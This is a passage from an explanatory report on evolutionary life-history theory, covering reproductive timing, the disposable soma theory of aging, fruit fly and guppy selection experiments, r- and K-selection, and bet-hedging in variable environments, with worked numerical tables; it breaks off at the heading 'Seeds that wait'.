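One explanation is diminishing returns on reproduction. In the example, the thousandth gram of seed is worth as much as the first. If a plant's seedlings compete with one another, the first few seeds are worth more than later ones, and selection can favor making some while the plant is still growing. *Twelve fundamental life histories evolving through allocation-dependent fecundity and survival* (Johansson, Brännström and colleagues, 2018) combines different returns on reproduction with different effects on the parent's death rate. The best switch from growth to reproduction was always gradual when returns diminished and each increase in effort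 harmed the parent more than the last. A growing ovary, for example, may do a fish little harm until it begins to press on other organs. The best switch was always abrupt when returns rose with effort and each increase harmed the parent less than the last. Mixtures of these patterns could favor a sudden start to reproduction followed by a gradual increase.

Cohen found that an unpredictable season can also make the switch gradual. But Koshkin, Zalles and colleagues (2022) report in *Optimal allocation in annual plants with density dependent fitness* that uncertainty alone is not enough. In their basic model, the abrupt switch remains best if plants die independently of one another, for instance because grazing animals eat some and miss others. If a frost or drought tends to kill them all together, a type that has not yet made seed could lose everything, so selection favors making seed earlier.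 If the uncertain part of the season is long enough, selection also favors growing and making seed at the same time.

Animals that live for several years can grow in one part of each year and breed in another. Kozłowski (1999) found that a model with seasons reproduces the growth patterns of fish, reptiles and amphibians, at least in outline.

The prediction that plants switch abruptly from growth to reproduction also depends on how they develop. In *Annual Plant Life Histories and the Paradigm of Resource Allocation*, Fox (1992) traced this prediction to the assumption that growth and reproduction are entirely separate. It requires that leaf buds and flower buds never draw on the plant's sugar at the same time, and that the green parts around a flower never produce more sugar than they use. Fox thought that few plants meet these conditions.

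Experiments on timing support the model better. Cocklebur, an annual weed, flowers in response to shortening days, whatever its size. Hirose (2008), in *Physiological constraints on reproductive allocation in monocarpic species*, describes an experiment in which researchers changed the day length to make plants flower earlier or later than usual. Both groups produced less seed than plants that flowered at the natural time. This shows that the natural date is close to the best one, but it doesn't show that the plants switch from growth to seed as the model predicts.

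### Why large animals and trees mature late

The 1986 rule also helps explain why an oak or an elephant takes so long to start breeding. Johansson and colleagues, like many other theorists, assume that an animal's energy intake rises with the ¾ power of its mass. On that assumption, an animal 16 times as heavy as another takes in only eight times as much energy, and an extra gram adds half as much to its intake as it would to the lighter animal's.

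If the death rate halves, adults live twice as long on average, so an extra gram of body mass has twice as long to bring in the energy used to build it. Growth is then worth continuing until an extra gram adds only half as much intake as it did at the old adult size, which happens at 16 times that mass. Reaching the new size takes about twice as long. A moderate difference in the risk of death can therefore produce a very large difference in adult size.

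This model meets the condition that Taylor and Prum identified for delayed breeding, since food that goes into offspring can't also go into growth. It also assumes a steady population and the same death rate at every size. If larger animals are less likely to die, as is often the case, continued growth has a further benefit.

Some plants begin reproducing at a certain size instead of a certain age. Hirose studied an evening primrose that grows on sand dunes and does not flower until its rosette of leaves is at least 10 centimeters across. Slow-growing plants may take more than two years to reach that size. This threshold maximized the population's growth rate, even though it delayed reproduction.

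### How much repair is worth paying for

A body also needs upkeep. Cells replace damaged proteins and repair their DNA, and the immune system fights infections. All of this uses energy that could have gone into offspring. In 1977 the biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed the disposable soma theory to explain why animals do not repair themselves well enough to avoid aging. The soma is the body apart from the cells that give rise to eggs and sperm.

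Even a perfectly maintained animal will eventually die from a predator, an accident or a hard winter, which biologists call extrinsic mortality. Repair is worthwhile only to the extent that the animal is likely to survive these dangers and benefit from it. But an animal that did no repair might wear out before it had bred more than once.

Suppose an animal can raise ten young a season if it does no repair, and this number falls in proportion to the share of energy it uses for repair.

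| Share spent on repair | Seasons the body can last | Lifetime offspring if half die each year from outside causes | Lifetime offspring if a tenth do |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 20% | 5 | 15.5 | 32.8 |
| 40% | 25 | 12.0 | 55.7 |
| 50% | No limit | 10 | 50 |

In the dangerous environment, a body that can last five seasons is best. Making it last 25 would raise the expected number of breeding seasons only from 1.94 to 2.00, because outside causes kill nearly all the animals first, and it would reduce the young raised each season from eight to six. In the safer environment, the same change raises the expected number of seasons from 4.1 to 9.3, which more than makes up for the fewer young each season. The argument also holds when food is plentiful, because the way an animal divides the surplus among growth, repair and offspring still affects how many descendants it leaves.

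With these figures, a body that never ages is not the best choice in either column. If unlimited repair took 42 percent of the animal's energy instead of 50, it would yield 58 young in the safer environment and become the best option there. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age* explains that the best division of resources depends on the return from each use. The theory therefore allows for species that hardly age, and *Predation has small, short-term, and in certain conditions random effects* notes that some seem not to age at all.

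Kirkwood built on two earlier theories, which *Senescence* summarizes. Peter Medawar argued in 1952 that selection can do little to remove harmful genes that act late in life, because few carriers live long enough to be harmed by them, so such genes would accumulate by chance. George Williams added in 1957 that selection would favor a gene that did harm in old age if it also helped the animal when it was young. In Kirkwood's theory, a gene could do both by reducing repair, which would leave more energy for early reproduction.

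### Flies that breed late

If only old parents breed, these theories all predict that selection should lengthen life, but they differ on whether animals should lay fewer eggs when young. If long life requires resources that young animals would otherwise put into eggs, the longer-lived animals should lay fewer of them early on. Medawar's theory does not predict this decline, because removing a gene that only does harm late in life has no effect on young animals.

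Biologists have tested this on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* by collecting eggs only from old females, generation after generation. Eggs laid earlier leave no descendants, so a female that dies young has zero fitness, however many eggs she laid. In *Laboratory Evolution of Postponed Senescence in Drosophila Melanogaster*, Rose (1984) repeated this kind of experiment with several separate populations because earlier tests had given inconsistent results. All of the populations evolved postponed aging.

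| Flies | Length of selection | Change in lifespan | Eggs laid early in life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines started by Michael Rose | Hundreds of generations, over more than 30 years | About twice as long in both sexes | Fewer in the early experiments |
| Lines started by Leo Luckinbill and colleagues | More than 35 years | 40 to 50 percent longer | Fewer |

The figures for Rose's lines come from *Selection for Postponed Senescence in Drosophila melanogaster Reveals Distinct Metabolic Aging Trajectories*, and those for Luckinbill's from *Evolution of longevity improves immunity in Drosophila*. Luckinbill's flies also evolved better immunity, as expected if they were investing more in upkeep. According to Remolina (2012), such experiments often, but not always, lower early fecundity.

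The doubling of lifespan in Rose's lines probably overstates how far selection can lengthen a wild fly's life. The comparison flies had a new generation every two weeks, so selection did not favor survival beyond that age. They may have evolved shorter lives, which would explain some of the difference. Luckinbill's comparison flies bred at random ages, which may be one reason the difference in that experiment was smaller.

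### Longer life without fewer eggs

Other flies have shown no such trade-off. *Evolutionary effects of selection on age at reproduction* reports an experiment in which researchers selected some lines for early breeding and others for late breeding. They then crossed lines within each group to remove the effects of inbreeding. Compared with the original stock, the crosses showed no evidence that flies traded early fertility for longer life or more eggs later.

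In that experiment, both groups were accidentally selected for rapid development, especially females in the early-breeding lines. A fly has to become an adult quickly if researchers are about to collect its eggs, and hurried development may affect its later fertility. In *Another set of responses and correlated responses to selection*, Partridge, Prowse and Pignatelli (1999) list accidental selection as one of two problems with this method. The other is that a gene's effect can depend on the flies' living conditions, so a trade-off may appear in one laboratory and not in another. The team bred a new set of lines in response. The paper on immunity in Luckinbill's flies lists work by Partridge and colleagues among the experiments in which longer life did come with lower early fecundity.

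Changes to single genes seem to be a more serious challenge. Researchers have found dozens of genes in fruit flies that lengthen life when they are switched off or made more active. If one mutation can do this without any drawback, it is hard to see why selection has not already made it common. But *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?* points out that other laboratories have not repeated many of these results, and that many reports on the mutations did not measure reproduction or other aspects of early life. Without those measurements, the reports can't show whether longer life came with a drawback.

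A trade-off between reproduction and repair could also go undetected in a laboratory. Flies with unlimited food and no infections may have enough resources for both eggs and repair, just as birds on rich territories can lay more eggs and still survive better. Selection in the wild would act on the trade-off that appears when food runs short.

Some theorists propose instead that a gene may stay active in later life at a level that suits a young animal but harms an old one. Turning it down in old age would then lengthen life without reducing early reproduction. This agrees with Williams's theory, because the gene helps the young and harms the old, but it doesn't depend on energy. If many of the mutations work this way, Kirkwood's theory explains less of aging than the selection experiments alone suggest.

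The long-running fly lines are good evidence that genes for long life often reduce early reproduction. They are weaker evidence that this happens because the flies save energy for repair, since they show which traits change together but not why.

### Does a dangerous life favor living fast?

Greater danger does not always favor early breeding, little repair and fast aging, although the repair table may seem to imply that it does. Williams predicted in 1957 that "low adult death rates should be associated with low rates of senescence" (quoted in Dańko, Burger and colleagues, 2018, *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*). Biologists often turn this prediction into the mistaken general claim that higher mortality speeds up life histories.

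In the earlier model of parental effort, a predator that killed the same share of adults and young did not change the best level of effort. The same holds for any life history if crowding has no effect. Living to old age becomes less likely, but slower population growth makes later births more valuable compared with early ones, and the two effects cancel exactly. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age* makes the same point about selection on aging.

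In the earlier examples, danger changed the best strategy only because it did not affect all individuals equally. In the annual plant model, it killed plants but not their seeds. The repair table ranked bodies by lifetime offspring, which is the right measure in a steady population where crowding reduces births or kills the young.

When a predator kills more animals in a crowded population, fewer die from crowding, and how much each survivor benefits depends on its age. In this example, a fast type leaves 0.95 surviving offspring a year and has a 30 percent chance of surviving the year, while a slow type leaves 0.55 and has a 70 percent chance. Without crowding, both multiply by 1.25 a year. The table shows how a rare type would do against an established one, with and without a predator that kills a tenth of the animals at every age.

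| Ages that crowding kills | Rare type | Its yearly multiplier without the predator | With the predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young only | Fast | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| All ages equally | Either | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Adults only | Slow | 0.67 | 0.83 |

When crowding kills the young, the slow type wins because it depends less on new offspring. The predator relieves the crowding, so more young survive and the fast type's disadvantage shrinks by half, as Williams's followers expect. When crowding kills adults, the fast type wins, and the same predator reduces the slow type's disadvantage. When crowding kills all ages equally, the predator makes no difference.

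*The pace and shape of ant ageing* reaches the same conclusion in a review of the theory. Extra mortality favors fast life histories if crowding mainly reduces births or the chance that young animals join the population, and slow ones if it mainly reduces the survival of older animals. This largely settles a long argument among theorists over whether Williams's prediction is correct. *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* argues that outside dangers do shape life histories in nature, but that their effect cannot have the same direction in all species.

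Higher extrinsic mortality can favor either less repair or more. In the simulations of *Effects of Extrinsic Mortality on the Evolution of Aging*, it led some populations to mature and age earlier and others to mature and age later. The delay evolved when mating took a lot of energy, for example because animals had to search for a long time or defend a large territory. Animals then needed a long time to build up enough reserves to breed, so those whose bodies failed early would have left no offspring.

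Comparisons between species tend to support Williams. *The evolution of ageing* notes that birds age more slowly than mammals of the same size, probably because flight helps them escape predators, and that species that live in trees or have shells also tend to live long. These traits probably protect adults more than eggs and newborn young. A tortoise's shell, for example, does little to protect its eggs. Selection should favor a longer life when adults in particular become safer, so these comparisons support the prediction as Williams worded it, about adult death rates, and not the broader claim about mortality in general.

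## Does a crowded environment favour fewer offspring?

In the example of the fast and slow types, crowding could favor either one, depending on which ages it killed. Many ecologists of the 1960s and 1970s expected a simpler rule, that organisms in empty environments would evolve to breed early and have many offspring, while those in crowded environments would evolve to breed late and have a few strong ones. Experiments have since confirmed that different types do best at different densities, but they give much less support to the idea that crowding favors fewer offspring.

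### Two types that share one limit

The simplest model of crowding is the logistic equation. It gives the yearly growth of a population of N individuals:

growth = rN(1 − N/K)

Here r is the yearly growth rate per individual when there is almost no crowding, and K is the carrying capacity, the population size at which births and deaths balance. If r is 1.0 and K is 100, the growth rate per individual is 0.9 in a population of 10, 0.5 in a population of 50, and zero in a population of 100. Above 100, the population shrinks.

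Now suppose two types live on the same food, so that each individual crowds all the others equally. The quick type has an r of 1.0 and a K of 100, and the hardy type has an r of 0.5 and a K of 150. Both equations use the total number of individuals as N. Starting with five of each, the numbers change as follows:

| Year | Quick type | Hardy type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 5 | 65 | 27 | 92 |
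| 10 | 53 | 58 | 111 |
| 15 | 23 | 101 | 124 |
| 20 | 5 | 136 | 140 |

The quick type grows faster while the total is below 75. Each additional individual lowers the quick type's growth rate by 0.01 but the hardy type's by only 0.0033, so the hardy type grows faster above 75. When the total reaches 100, the quick type stops growing, but the hardy type still grows at 0.17 a year. The hardy type then pushes the total above 100, and the quick type declines until it disappears. The hardy type would win even if its r were only 0.1, though it would take longer.

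Frequent disasters reverse the result. If a storm kills 90 percent of both types every four years, their combined number rarely stays above 75 for long. The quick type outnumbers the hardy type by 2.6 to one just before the first storm and by more than six to one just before the second.

### What MacArthur and Wilson predicted

The ecologists Robert MacArthur and Edward Wilson made this argument famous in a 1967 book on islands. According to *r- and K-Selection Revisited* (Reznick, Bryant and Bashey, 2002), MacArthur and Wilson imagined colonists arriving on an island with plenty of food, which becomes scarce as the island fills up. They called selection in the growing population r-selection and selection in the crowded one K-selection. On the mainland, bad weather could keep a population under r-selection by repeatedly reducing its numbers.

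In a single paragraph, they predicted that selection in an uncrowded population would favor organisms that gather food quickly and turn it into offspring, while selection in a crowded one would favor "efficiency of conversion of food into offspring" (quoted in Mueller 1990, *Density-dependent natural selection does not increase efficiency*).

This does not mean that crowding favours fewer offspring. The logistic equation contains only the difference between births and deaths, so very different life histories can have the same r and K. Suppose that one version of the hardy type has 2.0 births and 1.5 deaths per individual each year when uncrowded, and another has 0.6 births and 0.1 deaths. Both have an r of 0.5. If the annual death rate per individual rises by 1 for every 300 individuals in the population, both also have a K of 150. Either version would displace the quick type, although the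 first has more than three times the birth rate of the second.

### Pianka's table

In 1970 the ecologist Eric Pianka extended the theory to whole life histories. Pianka had prepared a table of contrasting traits for an introductory class at the University of Texas, and it became one of the best-known tables in ecology. Here are its main predictions, with a last column for whether the K-selection trait follows from MacArthur and Wilson's argument alone:

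| Trait | r-selection | K-selection | Does the K-selection trait follow? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of resources | High maximum growth rate | Can survive on less food | Yes |
| Competitive ability | Less important | Greater | Yes |
| Development | Rapid | Slow | No |
| First reproduction | Early | Delayed | No |
| Body size | Small | Large | No |
| Breeding | Once | Repeated | No |
| Length of life | Short | Long | No |

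Several of the r-selection traits have better support. Early births are especially valuable in a growing population, and the faster the population grows, the fewer extra young an organism must produce to benefit from breeding only once. But the opposite traits do not automatically become best when growth stops. As Reznick and colleagues point out, the K-selection traits are mostly just a contrast to the r-selection ones. A large body might help an animal compete for food, but it also needs more food. A long adult life is an advantage if crowding mainly kills the young, but not if it mainly kills adults.

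Pianka also linked r-selection to variable climates and sudden disasters, and K-selection to steady climates. Each species was thought to fall between the two extremes, with most land vertebrates nearer the K end and most insects nearer the r end. Some animals do not fit this scale. Rethink Priorities' *Life history classification* gives the example of sea turtles, which live long but also lay many eggs.

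The table inspired a lot of fieldwork, much of it circular. In 1976, for example, K. W. Derickson compared two species of North American lizard. One matured earlier and laid more clutches a year, so Derickson classed it as r-selected and predicted that it would have more food, store more fat and put less into each offspring. The results mostly matched these predictions. But Derickson had not measured whether either population was crowded, whether its numbers fluctuated or which ages were most likely to die. Predators could have produced the same differences. The study therefore showed that certain traits tend to occur together, but not that crowding or the lack of it had caused them.

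### Flies in crowded bottles

Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by changing only how crowded the animals are and waiting for them to evolve. Laurence Mueller and Francisco Ayala published the first such results for fruit flies in 1981. They kept three populations at 50 adults each and let three others grow to their carrying capacity of about 1,000.

The crowded lines evolved to grow faster than the uncrowded lines at high density but slower at low density, which is the trade-off that r- and K-selection requires. A more recent paper, *Pervasive fitness trade-offs revealed by rapid adaptation to shifting population densities*, reports signs across the fly genome that variants favored at one density were harmful at another.

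Larvae from the crowded lines were also better competitors, but they did not use food more efficiently. After the uncrowded lines had gone through about 125 generations, Mueller measured how much yeast a larva needed to become a pupa. Small populations can accumulate harmful genes by chance, so Mueller crossed the three lines within each group to remove most of this effect. In these crosses, males needed 0.43 milligrams if they came from the crowded lines and 0.19 if they came from the uncrowded lines, while females needed 0.45 and 0.24. The uncrossed lines gave less consistent results, and in one of the three pairs the crowded larvae needed less food. But in a second test, larvae from the uncrowded lines survived better on small amounts of yeast in all three pairs, and Mueller concluded that crowding had not made larvae more efficient.

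The crowded larvae ate faster, which probably explains both results. Food that passes quickly through the gut may be less well digested, but a larva that eats slowly in a crowded bottle leaves more for its rivals. A type that eats faster can therefore take over even if it wastes food and lowers the number of animals the environment can support. The logistic contest leaves out this possibility because all individuals in it crowd one another equally.

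Larvae from the crowded lines were also less likely to turn into pupae on the surface of the food, which becomes wet and soft in crowded cultures. In a test with plenty of yeast, 24 of 26 pupae on the surface died, compared with 12 of 68 on the side of the container. Choosing a better place to pupate improves survival but does not involve having fewer offspring.

The 1981 comparison did not isolate the effect of crowding, because the crowded lines had overlapping generations and the uncrowded lines did not. *Evolution of increased larval competitive ability in Drosophila melanogaster* (Sarangi, Nagarajan and colleagues) describes a second set of lines that researchers crowded only as larvae. These flies also evolved to eat faster and use food less efficiently.

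Sarangi and colleagues then started a third set, with about 600 eggs in 1.5 milliliters of food instead of the usual 70 in 6 milliliters. These flies became better competitors without eating faster. They could survive to adulthood after feeding for less time, which is closer to what MacArthur and Wilson had expected. But males also developed about 10 hours faster and females about 15 hours faster, and the adults were 2 to 3 percent lighter, whereas Pianka's table predicts slower development and larger bodies. The new lines also did no worse than their ancestors at low density, so this experiment showed no sign of a trade-off between r and K.

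The third set of lines had far fewer larvae than the second, in a much smaller volume of food. Sarangi and colleagues suggest that this changes how quickly waste builds up, and so how fast a larva should eat. Venkitachalam, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Density-dependent selection in Drosophila*, note that in many studies crowded larvae evolved to be better competitors, but through different sets of traits. Shenoi, Ali and Prasad (2015), in *Evolution of increased adult longevity in Drosophila melanogaster populations*, did find part of the predicted slow life history, as flies selected for adaptation to larval crowding lived longer as adults.

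### Guppies above and below waterfalls

The best evidence from the wild comes from guppies, small fish that live in the mountain streams of Trinidad. Below the waterfalls, they live with pike cichlids and other large fish that often eat adult guppies. Few of these predators can get past the falls, so upstream guppies usually live with only a killifish, which occasionally eats small guppies. Guppies from below the falls mature earlier, breed more often and have more, smaller young in each litter than those upstream. These differences persist after two generations in the laboratory, so they are genetic.

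David Reznick and other biologists moved guppies from dangerous sites to places above waterfalls that had no guppies. Years later, they raised descendants of the transplanted fish in the laboratory alongside fish from the original sites. Reznick, Shaw and colleagues (1997), in *Evaluation of the Rate of Evolution in Natural Populations of Guppies*, give the results for two rivers:

| River and time since the move | Males' age at maturity, original and moved fish (days) | Females' age at first birth, original and moved fish (days) |
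|---|---|---|
| Aripo, 11 years | 48.6 and 58.2 | 85.6 and 93.5 |
| El Cedro, 4 years | 60.6 and 72.7 | 94.1 and 95.5 |
| El Cedro, 7.5 years | 47.3 and 52.5 | 75.8 and 80.4 |

In the Aripo, the moved fish also evolved to have fewer, larger young and to put less of their food into breeding early in life. These changes took about 18 generations. Males changed sooner than females, probably because their age at maturity was more heritable. The evidence for El Cedro females is weaker, since the difference in their age at maturity after 7.5 years was not quite statistically significant. Laboratory feeding also varied between the El Cedro tests, so the absolute ages can't be compared across them.

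When the researchers marked wild guppies and tried to recapture them, they found that living in streams with dangerous predators raised the risk of death by a similar amount at every size. This contradicted the initial explanation, which was that predators mainly kill adults, so selection should favor breeding early. Without crowding, a uniform increase in mortality should not change the best life history.

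A simulation made the puzzle worse. In their 2002 review, Reznick and colleagues describe starting virtual populations of 150 guppies with growth and death rates measured in real streams:

| Type of guppy | Simulated stream | Extinct within three years | Average size of surviving populations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-stream | Dangerous | 4 of 20 | 97 |
| Dangerous-stream | Safe | 0 of 9 | Over 1,000 within a year |
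| Safe-stream | Dangerous | 15 of 20 | 11 |
| Safe-stream | Safe | 0 of 20 | 320 |

The dangerous-stream type grew faster in both places, so the simulation can't explain how the slower life history evolved above the waterfalls. But the simulation ignored crowding, and real guppies become crowded when few predators eat them. Dangerous streams contain only about a quarter as much guppy, by weight, as the same area of stream above the falls. They are also usually wider and sunnier, so more food grows in them. Guppies above the falls therefore have less food partly because fewer of them are eaten, and partly because, regardless of predators, their streams produce less.

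### Waiting for the streams to fill up

Reznick, Bassar and colleagues (2019), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedbacks Predict the Time Course of Rapid Life-History Evolution*, later tested whether crowding causes the slower life history. They moved guppies from one dangerous site into four guppy-free streams, counted them every month and raised their grandchildren in the laboratory each year. If crowding was responsible, evolution should not begin until the population had grown, whereas selection should be strongest immediately after the move if safety alone favored late maturity.

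Two streams started with 0.14 and 0.22 fish per square meter, and males there took about three years to evolve later maturity and larger size. The other two started with 0.72 and 0.88 fish per square meter and reached their peak density a year sooner, and their males evolved the same change in about two years. Across the streams, males matured later the denser the population had been in the previous year.

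Other evidence from the same project fits this explanation. As the streams filled up, the guppies ate much of the algae and many of the invertebrates, and young fish grew more slowly. When the team raised both types in artificial streams, the dangerous-stream type did much better at low density but lost its advantage at high density. In natural streams, crowding lowered the number of births or the survival of the young but not the survival of adults, a pattern that should favor a slower life history.

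Evolution could also have started slowly because the useful gene variants were rare at first. That alone wouldn't explain why the delay was shorter in the streams that filled up sooner. But four streams are too few to rule out coincidence, and the annual tests covered only males. The experiment is still strong evidence that crowding, more than safety itself, slowed the guppies' life history.

### Guppies that bred more and lived longer

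According to the usual version of Williams's theory of aging, guppies from streams with dangerous predators should also age faster. In 2004 Reznick and other biologists reported the opposite, after raising guppies from two rivers in the laboratory without predators. Fish from the dangerous sites had lower death rates throughout their lives and a longer median lifespan, even though they started breeding earlier and had more young at every stage of life.

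Reznick, Bryant and Holmes (2005), in *The Evolution of Senescence and Post-Reproductive Lifespan in Guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, found that the extra time came from a longer breeding life. About 60 percent of the females lived on after they had apparently stopped breeding, but this period did not differ in length between dangerous and safe sites. The researchers had expected this because guppies do not care for their young, so an old female that no longer breeds adds nothing to her fitness.

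The result shows that early, frequent breeding does not have to come with a short life. How long the fish would live in the wild without predators is less clear. Laboratory food may have suited the dangerous-stream fish better, since a lower ration lengthened their breeding lives much less than those of safe-stream fish. But dangerous-stream fish had longer breeding lives overall, so diet can explain only part of the difference.

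### From r and K to death rates at each age

By the early 1980s, most specialists had stopped using r- and K-selection to explain life histories. Biologists could rarely measure how crowding had acted in the past, and classifying a species by its traits did not explain those traits. Models based on death rates at each age made clearer predictions. Selection should favor earlier maturity and more reproductive effort if only adults become more likely to die, and the reverse if only the young do. Researchers can test these predictions by measuring death rates at each age, as they did with the guppies.

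The newer models did not produce a general rule about scarce food, either. Gadgil and Bossert argued in 1970 that less food should lead to later maturity and lower reproductive effort. Kozłowski and other theorists predicted the opposite in 1987, because they used a different measure of fitness and assumed a different relationship between food, survival and births. So biologists need to know what a food shortage does at each age before they can predict how a population's life history will evolve.

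The evolutionary biologist Stephen Stearns called the r and K explanation "suggestive and influential but incorrect" in 1992. Mueller judged it less harshly in 1997, comparing it to the frictionless hockey pucks of physics. Reznick and colleagues quote both judgments in their 2002 review, and both seem fair. Stearns was right about Pianka's list of traits, while Mueller's comparison suits MacArthur and Wilson's original point that the best type at low density may lose at high density. The early fly lines and the guppies in artificial streams both behaved this way.

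### What selection maximizes in a crowd

Mylius and Diekmann showed that the uncrowded growth rate predicts the winner in a crowd only when crowding acts in certain ways. In the invented life tables at the start of this report, the early type doubled each year and had 2.5 lifetime offspring, while the late type multiplied by 1.52 a year and had 3.0.

Suppose crowding halves every animal's chance of surviving each year, including that of newborns. This halves the yearly multiplier of both types. The early type's multiplier falls to 1.00, so its numbers hold steady, while the late type's falls to 0.76, so it dies out. Selection still favors the type with the higher uncrowded growth rate, even though the population has stopped growing.

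If crowding instead kills only young under age one, the late type wins, as in the earlier example. It can survive losing up to two-thirds of these young, while the early type can survive losing only 60 percent.

| How crowding acts | What selection maximizes | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Lowers survival equally at all ages | Uncrowded growth rate (r) | Early type |
| Kills only the young before they can breed | Lifetime offspring (R₀) | Late type |

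If crowding mainly affects older animals, or acts in several ways at once, both measures may be wrong, and biologists have to calculate instead whether a rare type could invade the population.

Part of the idea of K-selection still holds. Whenever crowding harms every type and can be measured by a single number, the type that can maintain its population at the highest level of crowding wins. In the logistic contest, that level is K. In the example with the young, it is the largest share of them that can die without the population shrinking. But a type can become better at tolerating crowding by having more offspring as well as by having fewer.

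### Fast and slow species

Many biologists now arrange species along a "fast–slow continuum" instead. Fast species mature early, have many young and die soon, while slow species do the opposite. These traits look much like Pianka's, but biologists use the continuum to describe which traits occur together, without claiming that crowding caused them. For example, Ricklefs compared 34 bird species and found that one scale accounted for most of the variation.

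The scale works best for birds and mammals, and even there it depends on how biologists treat body size. Large animals usually live slowly, so some researchers remove the effect of size before comparing species. Rethink Priorities notes that this can group hummingbirds with petrels, which are much larger and longer-lived seabirds, because both produce few young for their weight. In 2009 Jonathan Jeschke and Hanna Kokko compared more than 2,000 species of fish, mammals and birds and found no single definition of fast and slow that suited all three groups. The relationship between the number of young and other traits ran in opposite directions in fish and mammals.

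Two scales often describe species better than one. A study of 267 mammal species found that some combined fast and slow traits, and that describing them required one scale for the timing of reproduction and another for the amount produced. In 1992, Kirk Winemiller and Kenneth Rose proposed three extremes for fish. Fish at the first extreme mature early and colonize new places quickly, while those at the second are strong competitors that invest heavily in each offspring. Fish at the third live long and produce huge numbers of eggs, most of which die except in occasional good years. This third group doesn't clearly fit anywhere on a single scale from fast to slow.

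The 2025 and 2026 studies of birds still find the fast–slow pattern across species but raise doubts about how much it can predict. McKinnon and colleagues found that knowing a species' adult survival and clutch size hardly helps to predict how hard its parents will work for extra chicks.

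## Why hold back when good and bad years alternate?

Most of the life histories so far had birth and death rates that stayed the same every year or changed only with crowding. In nature, a drought or a cold spring can kill nearly all of a season's young, even when the population is uncrowded. The type that leaves the most offspring on average can die out under these conditions, because numbers multiply from year to year and one very low multiplier can cancel several high ones.

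### Why the ordinary average misleads

Take two types in a place where good and bad years alternate:

| | Bold type | Cautious type |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in a good year | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| Multiplier in a bad year | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Ordinary average | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 1.20 |
| Numbers after 20 years, starting from 1,000 | 6 | 38,000 |

The bold type has the higher average, but a good year followed by a bad one leaves it with 60 percent of its original numbers (3.0 × 0.2), while the cautious type grows by 44 percent. After 20 alternating years, the bold type has shrunk to under 1 percent of its starting size and the cautious type has grown 38-fold.

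The geometric mean is the constant yearly multiplier that gives the same final result as a series of varying ones. For two years, it is the square root of the product of the two multipliers, and for t years, it is the t-th root of the product of all t multipliers. Its logarithm is the average of the growth rate r over good and bad years.

Hutchings gives an example with less extreme swings. A population changes by +10, −50, +15, +25 and +5 percent in five successive generations. These changes average +1 percent, but the population falls from 10,000 to 8,302.

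The cautious type also usually finishes ahead when good and bad years come at random. If each year has an even chance of being good, the bold type is ahead after 20 years only if at least 15 were good, which happens about 2 percent of the time. Averaged over all possible histories, the bold type still grows about 12,000-fold, but more than a quarter of that average comes from the one history in a million in which every year is good. A real population has only one history, and the longer it lasts, the closer its yearly growth tends to come to the geometric mean.

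With these multipliers, the bold type grows faster in the long run when more than about 70 percent of years are good. If we compared the types by the ordinary average of their multipliers, the threshold would be one good year in three.

When the multipliers do not vary too widely, the geometric mean is roughly the ordinary average minus the variance divided by twice the average. For the cautious type this gives 1.25 − 0.1225/2.5, or 1.201, which is very close to the true figure. The approximation does not work for the bold type, whose multipliers vary too much. A type can therefore gain by accepting a lower average in return for smaller swings. In 1974 Montgomery Slatkin described such restraint as "hedging one's evolutionary bets", and biologists now call it bet-hedging.

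### Luck that everyone shares

The bold type dies out only because all its members have their bad years together. If each animal's good and bad years were independent of the others', about half of a large population would do well every year and half would do badly, so the bold type would multiply by its ordinary average of 1.6 every year.

| Growth over 20 years | Bold type | Cautious type |
|---|---|---|
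| All members have the same luck | 0.006-fold | 38-fold |
| Each member has its own luck | 12,000-fold | 87-fold |

A falling branch that crushes one nest is a separate risk, while a late frost that kills the insects in a whole wood is a shared one. Hutchings makes the same distinction between chance events that affect some individuals and those that affect all, and notes that the first kind probably matters most in small populations, where a few accidents can remove a large share of the individuals.

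Most real risks are only partly shared, since some animals find food in a drought and some starve in a wet year. In the example, the cautious type outgrows the bold type only if at least about 87 percent of the population has the same luck in a given year. If 80 percent does, the bold type multiplies by 1.36 a year and the cautious type by 1.23. Variable weather therefore explains caution only if bad years hit nearly the whole lineage.

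John Gillespie, a population geneticist, argued in 1974 that if a breeding attempt can fail completely, a parent does better to have five young in five separate attempts than all at once. The average number of surviving young is the same either way, but the parent is less likely to end up with none. This matters little to a large lineage whose nests fail independently, because it already has many nests, but it matters a great deal when one storm can destroy every nest of the season.

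### Spreading offspring over several years

Breeding repeatedly can protect a lineage from disasters that kill all the young at once. If all the young die every second year, an annual that leaves four surviving offspring in a good year multiplies by an average of 2 a year, but its line ends in the first bad year. A perennial that leaves only 1.5 offspring in a good year, and whose adults have a 0.8 chance of surviving each year, multiplies by 2.3 in good years and 0.8 in bad ones. Its average is lower, at 1.55, but its line persists and grows by a geometric mean of 1.36 a year. Charnov and Schaffer's solution to Cole's paradox assumed steady conditions, and variation in the survival of young gives perennials a further advantage.

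In 1968 Garth Murphy predicted that fish should breed more often, and start later, where the survival of their young varies most. Hutchings describes a test by Leggett and Carscadden, who compared 13 populations of American shad along the coast from Florida to Canada. The northern fish matured later, laid fewer eggs for their size and were more likely to spawn again, as Murphy predicted. But this supports his prediction only if conditions for young fish vary more in the north. Northern and southern rivers also differ in other ways that could affect when shad breed.

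It takes a lot of evidence to show that animals hold back to hedge against bad years. Sea temperatures vary three times as much around South Georgia as around the Kerguelen Islands, and black-browed albatrosses at South Georgia survive better and raise fewer chicks. These birds may be hedging, or raising fewer chicks may simply be the best choice there in an ordinary year. To show that they are hedging, researchers would have to find that their restraint lowers their expected success within a generation but raises their lineage's growth over many generations, and few studies can measure both.

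The albatross would be a conservative bet-hedger, because every bird takes the low-risk option. A parent can also diversify by producing young that differ from one another, so that some will suit whatever conditions arrive. The classic example is a plant whose seeds sprout in different years.

### Seeds that wait

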